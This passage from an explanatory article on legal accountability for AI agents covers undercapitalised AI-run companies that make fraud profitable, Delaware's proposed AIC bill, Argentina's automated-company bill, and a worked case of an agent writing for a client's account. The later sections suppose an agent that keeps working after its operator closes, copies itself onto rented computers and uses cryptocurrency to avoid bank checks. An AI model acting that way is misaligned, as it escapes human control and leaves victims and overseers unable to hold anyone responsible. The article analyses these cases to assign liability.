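An A-corp with little money has less reason to avoid fraud, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a fraud would earn $8,000 but carry a 30% chance of $40,000 in damages. An A-corp with $50,000 would pay $12,000 in damages on average, more than the fraud would earn, so it should refrain. One with $5,000 could lose at most $13,000, including the proceeds of the fraud. Its average loss would be only $3,900, so the fraud would be profitable. Larkmoor could put each of its accounts into a separate A-corp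 with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues would hold responsible any owner who could reasonably have prevented the harm, but a client would have to prove that, and she might recover nothing even if she knew who owned the A-corp.

### The bills in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware is considering a similar entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Their commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a legal identity for AI creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that one of the two is the official who would run the programme and the other founded the firm that is building it.

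The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would address several of the problems above. It would require the company to include "AIC" or the full phrase in its name and to state on its public certificate that an AI manages it. The AI would have to document each action in a signed record. The law would presume that the AI intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so a victim wouldn't have to prove intent.

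Each AIC has a single owner, who must give it enough capital and add more when necessary. Creditors can enforce this duty. That would help with the $5,000 A-corp, depending on the minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State sets. An owner who meets the capital requirement is still liable for using the AIC for fraud, or for letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. An AIC with no owner must close. During the proposed 30-month trial, applicants must also swear that they can shut down their agent.

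The bill does less to identify a human. Only organisations formed in Delaware, not individuals, can apply to take part in the trial, so every certificate would name another organisation as the owner. That owner would presumably often be a company, and American companies no longer have to report their own owners to the Treasury. Applicants would have to provide a contact person and the criminal records of key staff, but the draft doesn't expressly require the names of the human owners. The state could ask for those names, but Quinn reports that many records submitted to regulators would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A customer would know that she was dealing with an AI but might never learn who was behind it. The A-corp, by contrast, must have identifiable human owners.

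As of 19 November 2026, according to Quinn, nobody had yet introduced the draft bill in the state legislature. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the bill.

Argentina's government has gone further and sent Congress a bill that would replace a 1972 companies law and allow "automated companies" (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). Critics raised concerns about liability, state oversight and money laundering when Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. The committee resumed its debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). The bill had still not become law in late September, when experts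 quoted by Pessarini (2026, *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*) said it would turn the country into a laboratory of "artificial impunity".

### Petrie's account, supervised, forgotten and copied

Neither bill would require Larkmoor to put its agent into a company, so an investigator would have to apply the ordinary tests to Petrie's account. The result depends on what Larkmoor does after setting up the agent.

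A Larkmoor employee checks the account every morning, corrects drafts and tells the agent which jobs to look for. The record should name Larkmoor as the operator and as a principal, and a bank would also want the names of Larkmoor's human owners. The employee's logins and her changes to the agent's instructions would prove the connection. She may not supervise closely. If she approves 600 articles from 100 accounts in an hour, she spends an average of six seconds on each. Larkmoor is still in control because she could reject any of them.

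The employee who wrote the agent's instructions in March left Larkmoor in May, and nobody has looked at the account since. The record should still name Larkmoor, because the firm can stop the agent at any time, pays the provider and receives the earnings. Since there are no recent instructions, the deciding evidence is now the provider's bills and the bank account.

The answer changes if Larkmoor closes down and the agent keeps working, paying its own bills from the account's earnings. Suppose the account earns $3,000 a month, and the agent pays Petrie $150 and the provider $200, leaving $2,650 to accumulate. Larkmoor's former owners or creditors may have a claim to the money, which would make them beneficiaries, but they may not know about it. The record should state that no human is directing the agent and list who can stop it: Petrie, by resetting her password, and the provider, by closing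 the account that runs the model. It would be unfair to treat either of them as the author of the articles, but either could reasonably be held responsible after learning about the agent and letting it continue.

The agent may copy itself by using some of its earnings to rent a computer, installing a downloaded model there and passing on its notes and instructions. The copy then pays a second person for a login. If Larkmoor told the agent to expand, or if the copy sends its earnings to Larkmoor, the record should name Larkmoor for both accounts. If Larkmoor gave no such instruction and the copy keeps the money, nobody controls the second account, and only the person who rents out the login benefits from it.

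An investigator could still name Larkmoor as the source. A court might find Larkmoor careless for giving an agent money and the freedom to rent computers, much as a dog's owner can be liable after leaving the gate open. But that finding would be about how the copy started, and Larkmoor may have no way to stop the copy now.

The best evidence would be the command that started the copy, which should be in the provider's log of the original agent's session. The provider may delete that log after 30 days, but the record of payment for the rented computer should be kept much longer. The copy leaves no log with any provider. Hadfield and colleagues want ID systems to track which agents descend from which, but those systems would have no record of an unregistered copy.

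They also worry that an agent without a human principal could use cryptocurrency to avoid the checks that banks make. They suggest that AI companies train their models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it. The downloaded model might lack this training, but the original agent, which runs on a provider's model, has to pay for the first computer.
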